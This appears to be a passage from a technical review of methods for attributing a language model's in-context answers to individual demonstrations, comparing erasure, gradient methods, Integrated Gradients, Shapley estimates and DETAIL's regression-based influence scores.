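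Bueno and colleagues found better evidence for SHAP when they swapped explanations between models. Removing the one sentence that SHAP ranked highest for an encoder was often enough to shift a prompted model's rating, while removing the sentences that the prompted models chose affected the encoders much less.

Fine-tuned models also differ from one another. Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales*, trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights to turn building regulations into Python scripts. They fine-tuned it fully, with LoRA, and with a lower-precision version of LoRA, then scored the words of each regulation by erasing them one at a time. The two LoRA models' scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.45, where 1 would mean the same pattern. Each had a similarity of only 0.29 to the fully fine-tuned model.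 Some of these differences could be chance variation between training runs, but they suggest that we can learn little about fine-tuning in general from a study of a single fine-tuned model.

Comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models are no closer to the clean design. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) reports that adding an instruction to a sentence changed the attention weights in LLaMA and in two chat models built from it, Alpaca and Vicuna. In the deeper layers, the effect shrank in LLaMA but grew in the chat models. Basu and Chakraborty report more faithful scores on sentiment for instruction-tuned models than for base models, but they did not test both versions of any model.

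### Explaining where the task came from

Even a clean comparison would produce two sets of scores, one for each version of the model. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that these scores are not enough to explain why the versions behave differently. In their hypothetical example, a medical chatbot advises urgent help in 90% of emergencies, but in only 20% after a prompt asks it to reason step by step. Separate heat maps might show that words such as "mild" now score higher, but not that the new prompt caused this. They recommend testing both versions on the same inputs and adding a placebo, a similar change that should not affect the behaviour.

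Prompting has an advantage here because the text that turns a general model into a sentiment classifier is in the prompt, where a researcher can score, delete or replace it. Ciaperoni and colleagues make the same point about in-context learning, where a method could trace a change in behaviour to the added tokens. After fine-tuning, the task is in the weights, and tracing the learned behaviour to its source requires the training data and different methods. Zhou and colleagues scored only the query, so their results could not show the advantage of prompting.

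The advantage is smaller when a model has already learned what the prompt is supposed to teach it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) compared a base model with a fine-tuned version that could draw on its weights as well as the context. Scores from ContextCite and two other methods based on the response's log-probability were lower after fine-tuning, while TokenShapley's hardly changed. The likely reason for the drop is the same redundancy that causes trouble for erasure, but here one of the two sources is the model's weights. A demonstration of an ordinary sentiment task could also get a low score because the model learned to recognize positive reviews before it saw the prompt.

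## Can attribution find the example that revealed the rule?

A low score for a demonstration is hard to interpret if the model might already know the task. Ye and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by inventing puzzles whose rule a model can learn only from the prompt. One demonstration in each puzzle settles which rule is right, so they could check whether an attribution method ranked that demonstration highest.

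### Puzzles with one deciding example

The puzzle in which "vvv" → "vvvvv" shows that the rule is adding two letters rather than doubling comes from a task called add-or-multiply. When doubling is the correct rule, the deciding example is "vvv" → "vvvvvv". Each rule was correct in half of the questions, so a model that always chose the same one would score 50%.

Four other tasks work in the same way. The table illustrates them with sample words:

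| Task | Demonstrations that fit both rules | Input of the deciding example | Possible rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-distinct | "a a b a" → b | "k i k k" | Pick the third letter, or the odd one out |
| Verb-object | "like Paris" → True, "love horses" → False | "like horses" | True for "like", or true for cities |
| Tense-article | "The dog running" → True, "A dog ran" → False | "A dog running" | True for "-ing" verbs, or true for "The" |
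| Pos-title | "The Sky Was Blue" → True, "The sky was water" → False | "The sky was blue" | True for adjectives, or true for title case |

The sixth task, associative recall, has no competing rules. The prompt lists pairs such as "g" → 3, and the model has to give the number for a letter already in the list.

Each task had 360 questions, with 10, 50 or 100 demonstrations in the prompt. The deciding example could be anywhere except first, because if it came first, the next demonstration would settle the rule instead. The six models were Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion, and Mistral-7B.

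Ye and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on each task, using 1,200 practice puzzles with different words, to make sure that the models used the deciding example. They skipped this step for the largest Gemma on associative recall, which it could already do. The models then got at least 94% of the answers right in every case but one, where Gemma-2-9B got 85.5%. In zero-shot tests they scored around chance or worse, so the training had not simply stored the answers in their weights. The attribution tests used only the puzzles that the models answered correctly.

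A method's top-one accuracy is how often it gave the deciding example the highest score. Top-two accuracy also counts the times that example ranked second, since the rule becomes clear only when the model compares the deciding example with another one. With ten demonstrations, random guessing would get 10% top-one and 20% top-two accuracy.

### Which methods found it

Erasure was generally the most accurate method, which is unsurprising because the puzzles are designed to be unsolvable without the deciding example. Ye and colleagues treat this result mainly as a check on their design. Gradient norm usually came next, especially on top-two accuracy. Input times gradient and Integrated Gradients are meant to improve on gradient norm but showed no substantial advantage, and Integrated Gradients was the least accurate gradient method on all six tasks. Attention weights generally failed to identify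 the deciding example. A crude baseline that picked the demonstration whose text was most similar to the query and its answer did fairly well, though gradient norm often beat it.

Unlike gradient norm, input times gradient gives more weight to tokens with large embeddings. Ye and colleagues point out that an embedding's size mostly reflects general facts about a word, such as how common it is. Such facts help little in puzzles made of letters and random words.

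No method did well on verb-object, tense-article or pos-title. Some also often failed on associative recall, which is more worrying because there is hardly any doubt about which demonstration supplied the answer.

Even the successes may overstate how well the methods trace the model's reasoning. The deciding example is the only one of its kind in the prompt, so a method that favored unusual examples could find it. The similarity baseline doesn't test for this, because it compares examples with the query. A better check would be a baseline that picks the example least like the others.

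The gradient methods tended to be less accurate on larger models. With more demonstrations, their accuracy held steady or rose, even though the chance of picking the right demonstration at random fell to 1% with 100 demonstrations.

#### Without the fine-tuning

Ye and colleagues repeated the tests on the original models. The methods' relative performance was similar, but accuracy was fairly low on verb-object, tense-article and pos-title. They conclude that their results hold with or without fine-tuning.

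That seems fair for the ranking of methods, but the accuracies themselves are hard to compare. With only two possible answers, a model that has not worked out the rule can still guess correctly, and excluding wrong answers keeps these lucky guesses in the sample. No attribution method could find the deciding example for a lucky guess, because there isn't one. The paper's accuracy tables cover only the fine-tuned models, so they don't show how common such guesses were.

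Fine-tuning also has a drawback, because a model trained on 1,200 puzzles of one type may have learned to pick out the demonstration that differs from the rest, which an ordinary model might not do.

### Default rules that hide influence

Since the puzzles need the deciding example, erasure should find it almost every time. On most of them it succeeded only about half the time. To find out why, Ye and colleagues removed the deciding example and checked how often Gemma-2-2B still gave the right answer:

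| Task | Still right when the first rule is correct | Still right when the second rule is correct | Erasure, top one | Erasure, top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-distinct | 98.0% | 0.5% | 56.0% | 58.2% |
| Tense-article | 98.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Pos-title | 68.5% | 31.5% | 51.1% | 59.0% |
| Add-or-multiply | 34.5% | 65.5% | 92.2% | 93.1% |

In linear-or-distinct, the model almost always picked a letter by its position unless something in the prompt ruled this out. When position was the correct rule, the model therefore didn't need the deciding example to answer correctly.

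Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.99 with the full prompt. If the default rule is correct, the probability might be 0.98 without the deciding example, so erasure gives the example a score of only 0.01. If the other rule is correct, the probability might fall to 0.01, for a score of 0.98. Erasure can then find the deciding example in only half of the questions. If it picked one of ten demonstrations at random in the other half, its accuracy would be:

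```
top one = 0.5 · 100% + 0.5 · 10% = 55%
top two = 0.5 · 100% + 0.5 · 20% = 60%
```

The results for linear-or-distinct and tense-article are close to these figures or slightly below them. The verb-object results are similar. When the verb was the correct rule, the model was right every time, and erasure had a top-one accuracy of 50.3% and a top-two accuracy of 56.1%.

The result on pos-title is harder to explain, because its default rule was about as weak as the one in add-or-multiply, yet erasure did far worse. The model may have been nearly undecided on every add-or-multiply question, so that restoring the deciding example always raised the probability of the right answer. On pos-title, it may have been confident each time but chosen different rules for different prompts. The deciding example would then change nothing whenever the model already had the right rule. The model's answer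 probabilities could show whether this happened, which accuracy alone cannot.

Erasure's low score correctly reflects that deleting the deciding example doesn't change the answer, but it doesn't show whether the model used that example. The fine-tuned models were right under both rules, so they must have used the deciding example to tell when to abandon their default. Replacing the example could reveal this. Suppose doubling is correct in an add-or-multiply puzzle and is also the model's default. Deleting "vvv" → "vvvvvv" has no effect, but changing it to "vvv" → "vvvvv" should change the answer for "i" from "ii" to "iii".

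Replacement also has a weakness, because changing an ordinary demonstration can mislead a model. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) tested four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models on puzzles that required them to infer either an arithmetic operation or the meanings of invented words. Giving a single demonstration an answer based on the wrong rule reduced accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points, and accuracy still fell when seven other demonstrations were correct. A replacement test could therefore give high scores to demonstrations that played no special part in the original answer.

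These prompts would also be useful for studying mistakes, which Ye and colleagues did not examine. When the corrupted demonstration made the model get an arithmetic question wrong, 81% of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers and 71% of Llama-3.2-3B's followed the corrupted operation. An attribution method that explains errors well should usually point to that demonstration.

A model's knowledge of facts can hide influence in the same way as a default rule. *Disentangling In-Weight and In-Context Learning* (2026), a poster on work in progress, pairs 1,987 cybersecurity questions with a mix of passages the model had seen during fine-tuning and passages it had not. Attribution scores were close to random at separating the two.

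### Asking the model which example mattered

Ye and colleagues also asked each model to choose the most helpful demonstration. The prompt numbered the demonstrations, gave the correct answer, and ended with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete with a number. Larger models did better, especially on linear-or-distinct and associative recall, but accuracy fell as the number of demonstrations grew. The gradient methods showed the opposite trend in both cases.

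The evidence for the second trend comes from Gemma-2-2B, the smallest of the six models. Its difficulty in picking one line out of 100 may be weak evidence about current models, which can handle much longer prompts.

The question of which demonstration is most helpful for reaching the given answer is also flawed, because a person could answer it from the puzzle without knowing anything about the model. Larger models may simply be better at the puzzles. If a model follows its default rule and happens to be right, naming the deciding example would count as a success even if the model's answer did not depend on that example.

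One way to check whether a model can report on its own reasoning would be to ask a second model about the first model's answers. If the second model did just as well, the first model's accuracy would not be evidence of that ability.

### Two verdicts on Integrated Gradients

Datta, Wang and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about Integrated Gradients, which did worst among the gradient methods here. In *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, a 2025 workshop paper, they report that the method reliably captures the influence of individual demonstrations on a model's predictions. They also found that later demonstrations generally get higher scores.

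Ye and colleagues suspect that their poor results come from the path the method follows. If a review contains the word "excellent", the path from a zero baseline may pass near words like "decent" and "good", which are still about quality. But a few-shot prompt halfway to zero may no longer specify the same task, or any task. The gradients at that point then reflect some other behaviour of the model, yet the method counts them as much as the gradients near the real prompt.

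This is plausible but untested. Using padding tokens as the baseline worsened the results for Gemma-2-2B. Bau Lab says padding represents "no information", and a prompt with no information doesn't set a task either, so this path has the same problem. A more direct test would run the model at points along the path and check whether it still favours one of the puzzle's two possible answers.

Another difference in the set-up may matter as much. Ye and colleagues used contrastive scores for erasure, gradient norm and input times gradient, but for Integrated Gradients they explained only the probability of the right answer.

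Suppose the ordinary demonstrations in a true-or-false puzzle raise the probabilities of "True" and "False" from 0 to 0.5 each, because they show what an answer looks like. The deciding example then raises "True" to 1 and lowers "False" to 0:

| Demonstrations present | Probability of "True" | "True" minus "False" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary ones | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ordinary ones and the deciding example | 1 | 1 |

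The ordinary demonstrations account for half of the increase in the probability of "True", but the deciding example accounts for all of the lead of "True" over "False". Integrated Gradients therefore had to distinguish the deciding example from other demonstrations that also contributed, while the other methods explained an output in which much of that contribution cancelled out.

The two studies may also mean different things by influence. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, so its scores also include whatever the demonstrations contribute by showing the format and the possible answers. Ye and colleagues count a method as successful only if it ranks the deciding example first in a puzzle, and a method could fail that test yet measure these other contributions well on an ordinary task. In their abstract, Datta and colleagues refer more broadly to influence on predictions, but they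 don't name the models or tasks or say how they tested faithfulness, so it's unclear from the abstract whether this difference explains the disagreement.

An experiment to reconcile these findings would apply contrastive Integrated Gradients to ordinary tasks and ambiguous puzzles, using the same model, and compare the scores with the measured effects of deleting and replacing each demonstration. If the contrastive scores identified the deciding examples, the choice of which output to explain would account for much of the earlier failure. If they still missed those examples but matched the measured effects on ordinary tasks, a more likely cause would be the method's integration path, which passes through prompts without a clear task.

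### Does position matter to the model or to the method?

The higher scores for later demonstrations could mean that the model relies on them more, or that the attribution method is biased towards them. Research on attention suggests that models do rely more on later demonstrations in ordinary tasks, but not always when some demonstrations are more informative than others.

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the attention heads that gather information about the task from the demonstrations. Together these heads produce a function vector, a set of numbers representing the task. Adding this vector to the model's internal state can make the model do the task without demonstrations. In ordinary tasks, such as naming a country's capital, the heads attended more to later demonstrations, but with ten demonstrations they spread their attention fairly evenly.

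The pattern changed when most of the demonstrations fitted more than one rule. In a task that turned present-tense verbs into the past tense, the three unambiguous demonstrations out of ten received 61% of the heads' attention to demonstrations, about twice an equal share. When Wang and colleagues stopped the demonstrations from exchanging information, their share fell to 32%.

An earlier study, *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025), found that this exchange is part of how Gemma-2-2B picks up a task. It reports that the lower layers add information from earlier demonstrations to the representations of later ones, and the model then combines them all. The deciding examples in the puzzles depend on this kind of comparison between demonstrations.

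Wang and colleagues also tested whether the change in attention affected performance on the task. They took the function vector from models with and without the exchange of information and measured how often it produced correct answers in a prompt with no demonstrations. The exchange usually improved the results, mostly by changing where the heads attended. Its changes to the information they collected there helped less consistently.

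These findings help explain how both studies of Integrated Gradients could be right. Later demonstrations may really matter more in ordinary prompts, while an ambiguous prompt makes the informative ones stand out. The evidence is indirect, because attention weights are not attribution scores. The unambiguous demonstrations in this study were also easier to recognize than the puzzles' deciding examples, because there were several and each revealed the rule by itself.

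Wang and colleagues looked only at attention heads they had already identified as important for the task. A total that includes other heads can hide what these heads do, which may explain why attention weights failed as an attribution method in the puzzles.

Jiao and colleagues provide more direct evidence that position affects the model itself. All the demonstrations in their puzzles were equally informative, but the damage from corrupting one depended on its position, with accuracy falling by 58 points in the worst case. Attribution scores that vary with position could therefore accurately reflect the model.

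Attribution methods also seem to have position biases of their own. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested methods on models that detect causal statements, using three-sentence inputs. When all three sentences were of the same kind, the scores for BERT leaned slightly towards the last one. On texts that contained causal statements, Integrated Gradients had the strongest bias for both models tested. The effects were small, and a three-sentence input to a classifier is very different from a few-shot prompt.

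The effect of the example's position varied by method and task. On verb-object, erasure and gradient norm did better when the deciding example was near the beginning. On associative recall, Integrated Gradients did better when the relevant pair was near the end. Every method except input times gradient favoured the beginning or end of the prompt on some tasks.

Researchers could test whether a position bias comes from the model or the attribution method by corrupting each demonstration in turn, as Jiao and colleagues did, and comparing the damage at each position with the attribution scores. If later demonstrations got higher scores but corrupting them did no more damage than corrupting earlier ones, the bias would probably come from the method.

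### When the model reasons first

All the puzzle results so far are for immediate answers. Ye and colleagues also let the chat version of Gemma-2-27B reason step by step on an add-or-multiply task with numbers. Most of the ten demonstrations turned 2 into 4, and the deciding one turned 1 into 3. They calculated scores for the final answer and ranked only the demonstrations, though the reasoning could also receive credit:

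| Method | Top one | Top two | Credit that went to the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 11.3% | 17.4% | 82.1% |
| Gradient norm | 12.4% | 37.6% | 35.4% |
| Input × gradient | 14.9% | 29.8% | 23.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 8.9% | 22.7% | 42.9% |

Erasure went from being the best method to doing no better than chance. As in the problem about Ann's pens, the model can take the answer from its own reasoning. Ye and colleagues' claim that gradient norm is still superior holds only for top-two accuracy, since input times gradient was slightly ahead on top-one accuracy.

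Methods such as CAGE, which pass credit back through the reasoning to the prompt, are worth trying next on these puzzles. To succeed, they would have to trace the answer to the step where the model inferred the rule, and from there to the demonstration that ruled out doubling.

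## How much did each example contribute to the answer?

In each of Ye and colleagues' puzzles, one demonstration settles the rule. In an ordinary few-shot prompt, most demonstrations may help a little and some may do harm, so a user needs a score for each one. Several methods produce these scores by treating the demonstrations as a small training set. Researchers already had ways to estimate how removing one training example would change a trained model. Measuring the effect of removing a demonstration takes much less computation, because it only requires running the model on a different prompt instead of retraining it.

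### Averages over random prompts

Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, drew random sets of demonstrations from a pool of 400, put each set in a prompt, and measured the model's accuracy on 200 validation questions. A demonstration's influence is the difference between two averages:

```
influence_j = average accuracy of prompts with j − average accuracy of prompts without j
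```

They drew enough sets for each demonstration to appear in at least 30 prompts on average. If each prompt contains 20 demonstrations, that takes 600 prompts and 120,000 runs of the model. The scores can then be reused for any later question on the same task.

All the prompts for a task had the same number of demonstrations, so whenever j was missing, another demonstration took its place. If each demonstration added a fixed amount to accuracy, j's influence would be the amount it added minus the average amount added by the others. In a pool where every demonstration added 5 points, all the scores would be zero. The scores are good for choosing between demonstrations but don't show how much any of them contributed.

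Nguyen and Wong tested eight models on nine tasks. On LLaMA-13B, prompts built from the most influential demonstrations did up to 16.3% better than prompts built from the least influential. Bad demonstrations may be easier to find than good ones. Choosing the top-scored demonstrations for OPT-30B raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points over random choice, while choosing the bottom-scored ones for LLaMA-13B lowered it by 5 points. However, these two results come from different models, both of which are old.

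An average over many prompts and questions also can't explain a single answer. A sarcastic review used as a demonstration might help the model with most sarcastic reviews but mislead it about the one a user asks about.

### Building the prompt from nothing

*DemoShapley* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2024) avoids the substitution problem by starting with a prompt that contains only an instruction. Each round adds a new random selection of demonstrations one at a time, in random order, and measures accuracy on a set of development questions after each addition. The method estimates each demonstration's Shapley value from these changes in accuracy. A variant gives more weight to changes in short prompts, where one more demonstration usually matters most. With 100 rounds of ten demonstrations and 100 development questions, the method needs about 100,000 model runs.

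Averaging over orders removes only part of the effect of position, although Xie and colleagues say it removes the effect. The method adds each new demonstration at the end of the prompt, so it measures a demonstration's effect only when it is right next to the query.

A shortcut in their published pseudocode can also inflate the scores. It omits accuracy changes below a threshold from the average, when it should count them as roughly zero. Suppose a demonstration raises accuracy by 5 points in one round and has no effect in nine others. Its average effect is 0.5 points, but the pseudocode gives it a score of 5.

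Even so, the rankings were useful for choosing demonstrations. When Llama 3 8B classified comments as toxic or harmless, prompts built from the highest-scored demonstrations reached 86.7% accuracy, compared with 84.3% for Nguyen and Wong's influence scores and 80.3% for erasure. Prompts built from the lowest-scored demonstrations reached only 21.0%. Those demonstrations must have taught the model something wrong, since merely unhelpful ones would have left its accuracy near the 50% expected from guessing.

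The scores were much less useful for finding wrong labels. Xie and colleagues flipped the labels of 10 demonstrations in a pool of 100. Across two models and two datasets, the 10 demonstrations with the lowest scores included only two to four of the flipped ones, compared with an average of one for a random choice of 10.

### A regression inside the prompt

*DETAIL* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) needs only one run of the model to score every demonstration. It builds on the theory that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, contains an internal optimizer that fits a small regression to the demonstrations as the model processes them, then applies the regression to the query. DETAIL fits a similar regression outside the model and calculates how each demonstration affects it.

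The method runs the model on the whole prompt and saves an internal vector from a middle layer for each demonstration. It takes the vector at the last token before the label, such as "Answer:" in the sample prompt, where the model has processed the review but not yet its label. It also turns the labels into vectors, such as (1, 0) for "positive" and (0, 1) for "negative". DETAIL then fits a ridge regression that predicts the label vectors from the internal vectors, with a penalty λ that keeps the coefficients small. The penalty is necessary because each internal vector may have thousands of numbers, while the prompt may have only 20 demonstrations.

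Order affects a demonstration's score only through its vector, because the formula has no term for order. A model that processes text from left to right represents a demonstration differently depending on what comes before it, so moving the demonstration changes its vector and usually its score.

#### Giving one example more weight

The last step is to ask what would happen to the regression's error on the query if one demonstration counted slightly more. Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026), in *TICDA*, derive the answer cleanly, though for a different kind of model, which takes labelled rows of a table as its context and predicts the label of a new row. Let m_j be the vector of demonstration j, y_j its label and B the fitted coefficients, and define

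```
H   = Σ m_j m_jᵀ + λI
r_j = Bᵀ m_j − y_j          (prediction minus label)
```

If demonstration i gets a weight of 1 + ε instead of 1, the new coefficients B_ε satisfy

```
(H + ε m_i m_iᵀ) B_ε = Σ m_j y_jᵀ + ε m_i y_iᵀ
```

Differentiating both sides at ε = 0 shows how fast the coefficients change:

```
dB/dε = −H⁻¹ m_i r_iᵀ
```

The regression's loss on the query q is half the squared length of r_q. By the chain rule, it changes at the rate −(m_qᵀ H⁻¹ m_i)(r_q · r_i). Reversing the sign, so that helpful demonstrations get positive scores, gives

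```
influence of i on q = (m_qᵀ H⁻¹ m_i) · (r_q · r_i)
```

The first factor measures how similar the demonstration and the query are, with less weight on features that many demonstrations share. The second factor is positive when the regression makes the same kind of error on both. If their vectors are also similar, moving the regression towards the demonstration's label also brings it closer to the query's label.

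For example, suppose every vector is the number 1, λ = 1, the two demonstrations have labels 1 and 0, and the query has label 1. Then H = 3 and B = 1/3. The residuals are −2/3 and 1/3 for the demonstrations and −2/3 for the query, so the first demonstration scores 0.15 and the second −0.07. Actually removing the first raises the loss on the query by 0.28, and removing the second lowers it by 0.10.

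The formula gets the signs right but underestimates the sizes, because it describes a tiny change in an example's weight, and deleting the example is a large change. Benihaddadene and colleagues show that this error nearly disappears when the context has many more rows than each vector has numbers, but they say the formula is inaccurate in the opposite case. That case includes few-shot prompts, since DETAIL has about 20 demonstrations and vectors that still have about 1,000 numbers each after being compressed to save time.

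A demonstration's self-influence is its influence score when it is also used as the query. This score is high when the label fits poorly with the other demonstrations, so it can help find wrong labels.

These formulas don't use the model's own answer. The researcher supplies the query's label, and the regression produces the prediction. If the regression predicts "negative" for a review that the model labelled "positive", the scores explain a decision the model did not make.

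### Finding, moving and removing bad examples

Zhou, Lin and colleagues replaced the labels in their prompts with meaningless letters, so that the models had to learn the task from the demonstrations. This fits the theory but makes it harder to tell how well DETAIL would work on ordinary prompts, where the model has already learned what labels such as "positive" mean.

In the test of self-influence, 4 of the 20 labels in each prompt were flipped. Checking the demonstrations in the order DETAIL ranked them uncovered the wrong labels much sooner than using erasure's ranking, which did about as well as random order. Erasure also took roughly ten times as long to run as DETAIL. It probably failed because of redundancy among the demonstrations.

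Another experiment removed half of the 20 demonstrations from prompts for sorting news items into four topics. Llama-2-13B's accuracy was 26% without the highest-scored half, 50% without a random half and 60% without the lowest-scored half. But the scores were calculated using the query's correct label, and demonstrations that share this label tend to score high. In a smaller experiment with images of handwritten digits, the five highest-scored examples included most of those showing the same digit as the query. Removing examples with the correct label, without using the scores, would be a useful baseline.

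A third test avoids this problem by calculating the scores on 20 validation questions and measuring accuracy on 120 others. Each prompt began with 20 demonstrations, and each method removed the ten it scored lowest:

| Dataset | DETAIL | Nguyen and Wong's influence | Integrated Gradients | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 74.7% | 58.3% | 65.8% | 65.4% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 60.7% | 51.3% | 45.8% | 46.9% |
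| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 55.5% | 52.0% | 44.2% | 45.7% |
| AG News (news topics) | 41.2% | 39.2% | 35.1% | 37.9% |

DETAIL took 5 to 10 seconds and Integrated Gradients took 8 to 20 minutes. Integrated Gradients beat random removal only on Subj, by a negligible margin. It scored each demonstration by summing the scores of its tokens, and that sum can differ a lot from the effect of removing the whole demonstration. The comparison with Nguyen and Wong's method is unfair because Zhou, Lin and colleagues ran that method with one demonstration per prompt, while Nguyen and Wong recommend as many as fit.

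A demonstration's position in the prompt matters too. Zhou, Lin and colleagues moved one mislabelled demonstration through the prompt and found that it did the least damage near the beginning or the end. They then used self-influence to identify suspicious demonstrations and moved them to safer positions. This raised Vicuna-7B's accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points on clean prompts and by 2.3 to 3.0 points when three labels were wrong. The rule for where to move them differed between datasets and was based on experiments like the first one, so these gains may not carry over to a new task.

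#### From Vicuna to ChatGPT

DETAIL needs access to a model's internal vectors, which commercial services rarely provide. Zhou, Lin and colleagues therefore calculated scores on Vicuna-7B and used them to edit prompts for GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT. Accuracy averaged 17.9 points higher when they removed the ten lowest-scored demonstrations than when they removed ten at random. Reordering the demonstrations raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points when three labels were wrong and made almost no difference otherwise.

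Scores that transfer this well between models are useful for cleaning up a prompt but less useful for explaining an answer, because they may mostly reflect which demonstrations are mislabelled or unrepresentative. Two models given the same prompt could therefore produce similar scores while using the demonstrations in different ways.

#### The comparison on tables

Benihaddadene and colleagues tested their version, TICDA, on 38 datasets with up to 4,096 rows in the context. On two table models, its self-influence scores had rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.67 with the measured effects of deleting each row. Its scores for influence on other rows, which are closer to what a user wants explained, had a correlation of only 0.33 on the one model for which they reported it.

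They also ran DETAIL, which did no better than chance at finding wrong labels. One reason may be that the formulas differ. DETAIL adds the whole penalty to each demonstration's loss, so its score estimates the effect of removing both the demonstration and the penalty. But Benihaddadene and colleagues set λ to 10, while Zhou, Lin and colleagues had used 10⁻⁹ for the same task. With thousands of rows and λ as small as 10⁻⁹, the extra term should almost vanish and the two self-influence scores should nearly agree.

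A small λ does not solve the problem in a few-shot prompt. A regression with more dimensions than demonstrations can fit the labels almost exactly, so its residuals shrink along with λ and the extra term stays just as large relative to them.

TICDA assumes that removing one row leaves the vectors of the others unchanged, which becomes less accurate as prompts get shorter. Removing a row changed the other vectors by about 0.5% with 4,096 rows and by 3% with 512, and the change roughly doubled each time the context halved. A prompt with 20 demonstrations is far outside the tested range.

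### Do models really run a regression inside?

The theory has a precise basis in simple cases. Suppose the task is to predict a number y from a vector x. Start with weights of zero and take one step of gradient descent on the squared error over the demonstrations, with learning rate η. The new weights are w = η Σ y_i x_i, and the prediction for the query is

```
w · x_q = η Σ y_i (x_i · x_q)
```

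A simplified attention layer can compute this sum directly. It weights each demonstration's label by the demonstration's similarity to the query, x_i · x_q, and adds up the results. Transformers trained on artificial regression tasks also make predictions that closely match those of gradient descent. But the proofs depend on simplified attention and explain little about the other layers of a real language model, which isn't trained specifically to do linear regression.

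Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution*, looked for signs of gradient descent in two real models, Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-3B. They ranked thousands of examples by how often adding each one to the prompt made the right answer more likely, across 100 test questions. They then ranked the same examples by a gradient-based estimate of how much training on each would help. If an example in the prompt acts like a training step, the two rankings should agree.

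When the examples and the test questions were both instructions from the same dataset, the rank correlation was 0.73 for Pythia and 0.54 for Llama. When the examples came from question-answering datasets or ordinary web text, it was only 0.07 to 0.21. The gradient estimate still agreed well with the effect of an actual training step, so the low correlations reflect a failure of the analogy between prompting and training.

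Even the agreement on similar tasks only weakly supports the theory, because a clear, correct example could help a model in a prompt and in training for different reasons. The low correlations don't refute DETAIL's assumption either, because the study compared demonstrations with training steps on the model's own weights, whereas DETAIL assumes a separate small regression inside the network.

In the formula above, the query determines which demonstrations count, through x_i · x_q. Wang and colleagues provide evidence against this simplest version. They studied the attention heads that gather information about the task, using prompts in which some demonstrations fitted more than one rule. Replacing the query mostly changed how much total attention the demonstrations got. Replacing the demonstrations with ones from an unrelated task, and recording what the model then looked for, changed which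 demonstrations got more attention. So these heads seem to select demonstrations that make the task clear, whether or not they resemble the query. In capitalization tasks, however, the query played the larger part.

Other heads may still work more like the formula. In Gao and Gao's circuit, for instance, the query's class determines which labels the later heads copy. A model could easily do both, and neither finding shows that it fits a regression.

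#### What is left without the theory

DETAIL's practical results don't depend on an internal optimizer. Zhou, Lin and colleagues also tested it on Mamba, which has a different architecture that they say the method was not designed for. Removing high-scored demonstrations still lowered accuracy more than removing low-scored ones, though the search for wrong labels was close to random on two datasets. They suggest that Mamba, with 2.8 billion weights, was too small to form a good internal optimizer. The method may instead need only informative vectors.

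A further experiment tested a version of DETAIL that averages the language model's vectors with text embeddings from BERT. The accuracy of the edited prompts stayed within 3 points of the original DETAIL results and improved on three of the four datasets. With BERT's embeddings alone, accuracy was lower on all four, so the language model's own vectors do contribute to accuracy.

Even if the theory is false, self-influence identifies demonstrations whose labels look odd given how the model represents their text, and the experiments directly support this use. The scores for a particular query would then be only a quick guess at which demonstrations matter. Deleting each demonstration in turn would check that guess, which takes only 20 more runs if there are 20 demonstrations.

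### Task signals that add up

All these methods give each demonstration a single number, as though contributions could be added. Wang and colleagues tested whether contributions do add up in the function vector, the model's internal representation of the task.

To isolate one demonstration's signal, they let the final position, where the model predicts its answer, attend only to that demonstration and the query. They then tried to rebuild the function vector of the full prompt from these signals:

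```
function vector ≈ w_1·v_1 + w_2·v_2 + … + w_n·v_n
```

Here v_i is the signal from demonstration i, and w_i is a weight for its position in the prompt. The weights stayed the same across a batch of prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, the sum explained at least 87.5% of the variation in the real vectors on average. Adding the sum to the model on prompts without demonstrations reproduced most of the real vector's effect.

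One fixed set of weights was not guaranteed to work for many prompts. An attention head's output is always a weighted sum, but its weights depend on everything in the prompt.

The preference for clear demonstrations comes partly from the demonstrations themselves. In the past-tense task, "let" → "let" is ambiguous because it could mean that the model should copy the word, but "make" → "made" rules this out. The heads paid more attention to clear demonstrations even when Wang and colleagues stopped the demonstrations from exchanging information. A token's attention key is the vector that determines how much attention it attracts, and giving ambiguous demonstrations the keys of clear ones removed the preference.

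#### Does this justify additive scores?

The evidence that demonstrations' contributions add up covers only the task signal. The answer comes from later layers, and Wang and colleagues leave open what happens there. Even if each demonstration contributed the same amount to the answer's log-odds, the effects on its probability would not add up. Suppose "positive" and "negative" start out equally likely and each of five demonstrations adds 2 to the log-odds of "positive". The total is 10, for a probability of 0.99995. Removing one demonstration leaves 8, for a probability of 0.99966, so erasure gives that demonstration a score of 0.0003 although it supplied a fifth of the evidence. The change in log-odds would be 2, which is a reason to measure on that scale, as ContextCite does. In a real model, the log-odds may not be a simple sum either.

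In the intact model, a later demonstration's representation also includes information from earlier ones. If the second demonstration makes the fifth easier to interpret, some of the second's contribution shows up in v_5. Deleting the second would then change v_5 as well, by an amount that can't be calculated from the sum for the original prompt. This makes the sum less useful for puzzles like adding or doubling, where the deciding demonstration works only in comparison with another.

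### When one example contradicts the rest

Jiao, Wang and Hu found that seven correct demonstrations often don't outweigh a single wrong one, which suggests that demonstrations don't all contribute equally to the answer.

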